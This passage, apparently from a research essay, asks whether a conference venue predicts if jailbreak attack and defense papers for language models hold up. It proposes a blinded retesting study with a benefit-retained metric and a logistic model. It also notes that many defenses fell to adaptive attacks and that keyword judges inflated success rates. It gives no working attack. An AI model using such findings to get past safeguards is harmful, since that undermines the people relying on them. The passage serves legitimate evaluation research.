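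A paper may also reach its final venue after another conference has rejected it. For example, ICLR reviewers might reject a defense paper because it lacks an adaptive test, and CCS might accept it after the authors add one. If the defense then holds up, CCS gets the credit for a test that ICLR's reviewers requested. Committees also disagree often enough that different reviewers might have accepted the paper the first time. In an older experiment that Dougherty and Horne describe, researchers changed the author names on 12 published psychology articles and resubmitted them to the journals that had published them, which rejected most of them. Researchers could use ICLR's public record of rejected papers to trace jailbreak papers that were later accepted elsewhere.

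The date matters because older papers used older models and attackers have had more time to work on them. Crescendo was public in April 2024 but appeared at USENIX Security in 2025. A study that used the conference date would compare it with papers about newer models, so the date of the first public version is better. Raff suggests survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until an event. For defenses, the event would be the first successful break, and an unbroken defense would count only as unbroken so far.

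Prominent papers probably attract more retests. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) lists highly regarded papers that other researchers have publicly contested, including one that won an outstanding paper award at ICML in 2022. If researchers mostly retest award winners and suspicious claims, a conference with many famous papers will have many known failures.

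The size of this effect is unclear. In *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability*, Brembs (2018) considered whether prestigious journals retract more papers because they have more readers. He reasoned that more readers should also lead to more citations, but journal rank accounted for only about 20% of the variation in citations, compared with almost 80% for retractions. He thought scrutiny probably played a minor role, but found no strong case either way. The effect may be larger for jailbreak defenses, because researchers choose which ones to attack.

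### Features that readers can check themselves

The table lists five features of a paper that might predict survival better than its venue does.

| Feature | What it might help predict | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| strong adaptive test | whether a defense resists new attacks | retests of defenses that had only weak tests |
| judge checked against people | whether a success rate survives a better judge | comparisons on human-labeled responses |
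| matched attempt budgets | whether one attack is really better than another | experiments that changed the budgets |
| several target models | whether a result transfers | tests of one attack on many models |
| working code and data | whether the number repeats | reproduction rates with and without them |

Sharing code and data is the only feature for which researchers have compared how often papers with and without it hold up. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to reproduce 22 highly cited papers. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven that shared both code and data, and five of the 15 that shared only data. With so few papers, the difference could be due to chance ($p \approx 0.06$ in Fisher's exact test).

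*RECLAIM* (2026) found a similar pattern when AI agents tried to reproduce machine learning papers. The best agent succeeded with 41% of papers that had released code, data and trained weights, 27% of those without weights and 12% of those without code. Each group contained different papers, so some of the gap may reflect how difficult their experiments were. In SCORE, researchers at least approximately reproduced 91% of results when they had the original data and code, but only 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

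Working code mainly predicts whether someone can get the same result again, not whether the result is right. Raff found no significant relationship between a paper's code release and his success in reproducing it ($p = 0.213$), which is unsurprising because he avoided looking at the code.

Many defenses that lacked a strong adaptive test have failed, but nobody has compared their failure rate with that of similar defenses that had one. Calling a test adaptive doesn't make it strong enough, since nearly all of the 13 defenses that Tramèr and colleagues got past had undergone some kind of adaptive test. A defense's measured benefit can also be wrong for reasons that a stronger attack would not reveal. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) kept the attack, prompts, defense and judge the same and varied only the text in a slot that the defense could read during scoring. Depending on that text, the benefit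 was statistically significant in three of four settings or in none.

More direct evidence supports checking the judge. StrongREJECT found that a keyword judge greatly overestimated jailbreak success on human-labeled responses, so readers can expect a success rate based only on keywords to change under a better judge, whichever conference published it.

Matched budgets matter because a model can respond very differently to the same prompt. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scored ten responses to each prompt on a scale from 0 to 1. For nearly one in five prompts, the scores included both 0 and 1.

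Testing an attack on several models shows directly whether it works on more than one, but the choice of models matters as well as the number. The images that Schaeffer and colleagues optimized partly transferred between near-copies of a model, so success on four closely related models might be only weak evidence that an attack will work on a fifth, less similar one.

In his study, Raff reproduced 72% of the papers that fully specified their hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, and 38% of those that did not. The difference was larger for author replies. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied to him and one of the 24 whose authors didn't. The replies may have caused some of these successes by supplying missing details. A reader who doubts a jailbreak paper might learn more by emailing its authors than from the name of the conference.

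### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could list every jailbreak attack and defense paper that the four families published over, say, three years, with SaTML counted separately. They would draw a random sample from each family, balanced by type and date, and use a fixed rule to choose one main claim per paper. For defenses, they would need at least 62 papers per family to detect the 20-point difference above, or 96 to compare every pair of families. If vision conferences have published fewer jailbreak defenses than that, they should include all of them and accept a less certain result.

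The people who retest the papers should not know which venue published them. An organizer could remove the author names, venue and conference layout from each paper, and a separate group could record the five features before anyone runs an experiment. Two teams would then retest each claim independently, with the same number of hours and queries for every paper of the same type. The teams would recognize some famous papers anyway, so the organizer should ask which ones and repeat the analysis without those papers.

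A failed run should not automatically count against a paper. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, had an AI agent check 133 tables and figures from 36 papers. Of the 85 checks that did not succeed, 68 gave no reason to ask the authors for a clarification or repair, while three of the 48 successful checks did. A check can fail because, for example, the data are private or the experiment is too long for the checker's budget. Authors should therefore be able to respond before the study records a failure, with the organizer passing on messages so that the retesters still don't learn who the authors are.

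The researchers also need to define success in advance. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* applied 13 definitions to its replications and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. A jailbreak study should report separate results for repeating the number, using a better judge, trying later models and, for defenses, facing an adaptive attack. For the last of these, it could measure how much of the claimed benefit remains:

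$$\text{benefit retained} = \frac{u - d}{u_0 - d_0}.$$

Here, $u_0$ and $d_0$ are the published attack success rates without and with the defense, and $u$ and $d$ are the same rates in the retest, each measured under the best attack the retesters can find. If a paper reports a drop from 80% to 5% and the retesters find a drop from 90% to 60%, the defense retains 30/75, or 40%, of its claimed benefit. The researchers could decide beforehand that a claim holds up if at least half the claimed benefit remains.

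The last step is to model the probability $P$ that a claim holds up:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,(\text{type}) + c\,(\text{date}) + d\,(\text{methods}) + v_{\text{family}} + w_{\text{team}}.$$

The term $w_{\text{team}}$ allows for teams whose papers do unusually well or badly. The researchers would fit the model with and without $v_{\text{family}}$, then forecast results with both versions for teams left out of the fitting. If the version with $v_{\text{family}}$ has a clearly better Brier score, the venue adds information.

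They should also compare the two versions without the methods term, because a conference's rules can change the methods authors use. Suppose one family of conferences requires working artifacts, and this makes its results replicate more often. Knowing the family would then improve a forecast that ignored methods, but it might add nothing to a forecast that already accounted for the artifacts, even though the family's rules had improved the papers.

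Expert forecasts would be a useful addition. In SCORE, on the best-performing measures, people correctly predicted 76% to 78% of replication outcomes, while none of the three automated methods was consistently effective. A jailbreak study could show half of its experts each paper's venue and hide it from the rest to test whether the conference's name helps or misleads them.

Large-scale retesting now takes much less work. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers accepted at ICML. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Separate teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. Dong and colleagues report that the organizers had to withdraw one refutation because the participants had compared running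 times in different units.

Hugging Face, which organized the event, let participants choose their own papers from a single conference. A similar effort that randomly assigned papers from security, vision, NLP and machine learning conferences could measure how often jailbreak results can be reproduced. Testing the defenses would take much more work, because someone has to devise a new attack for each one.
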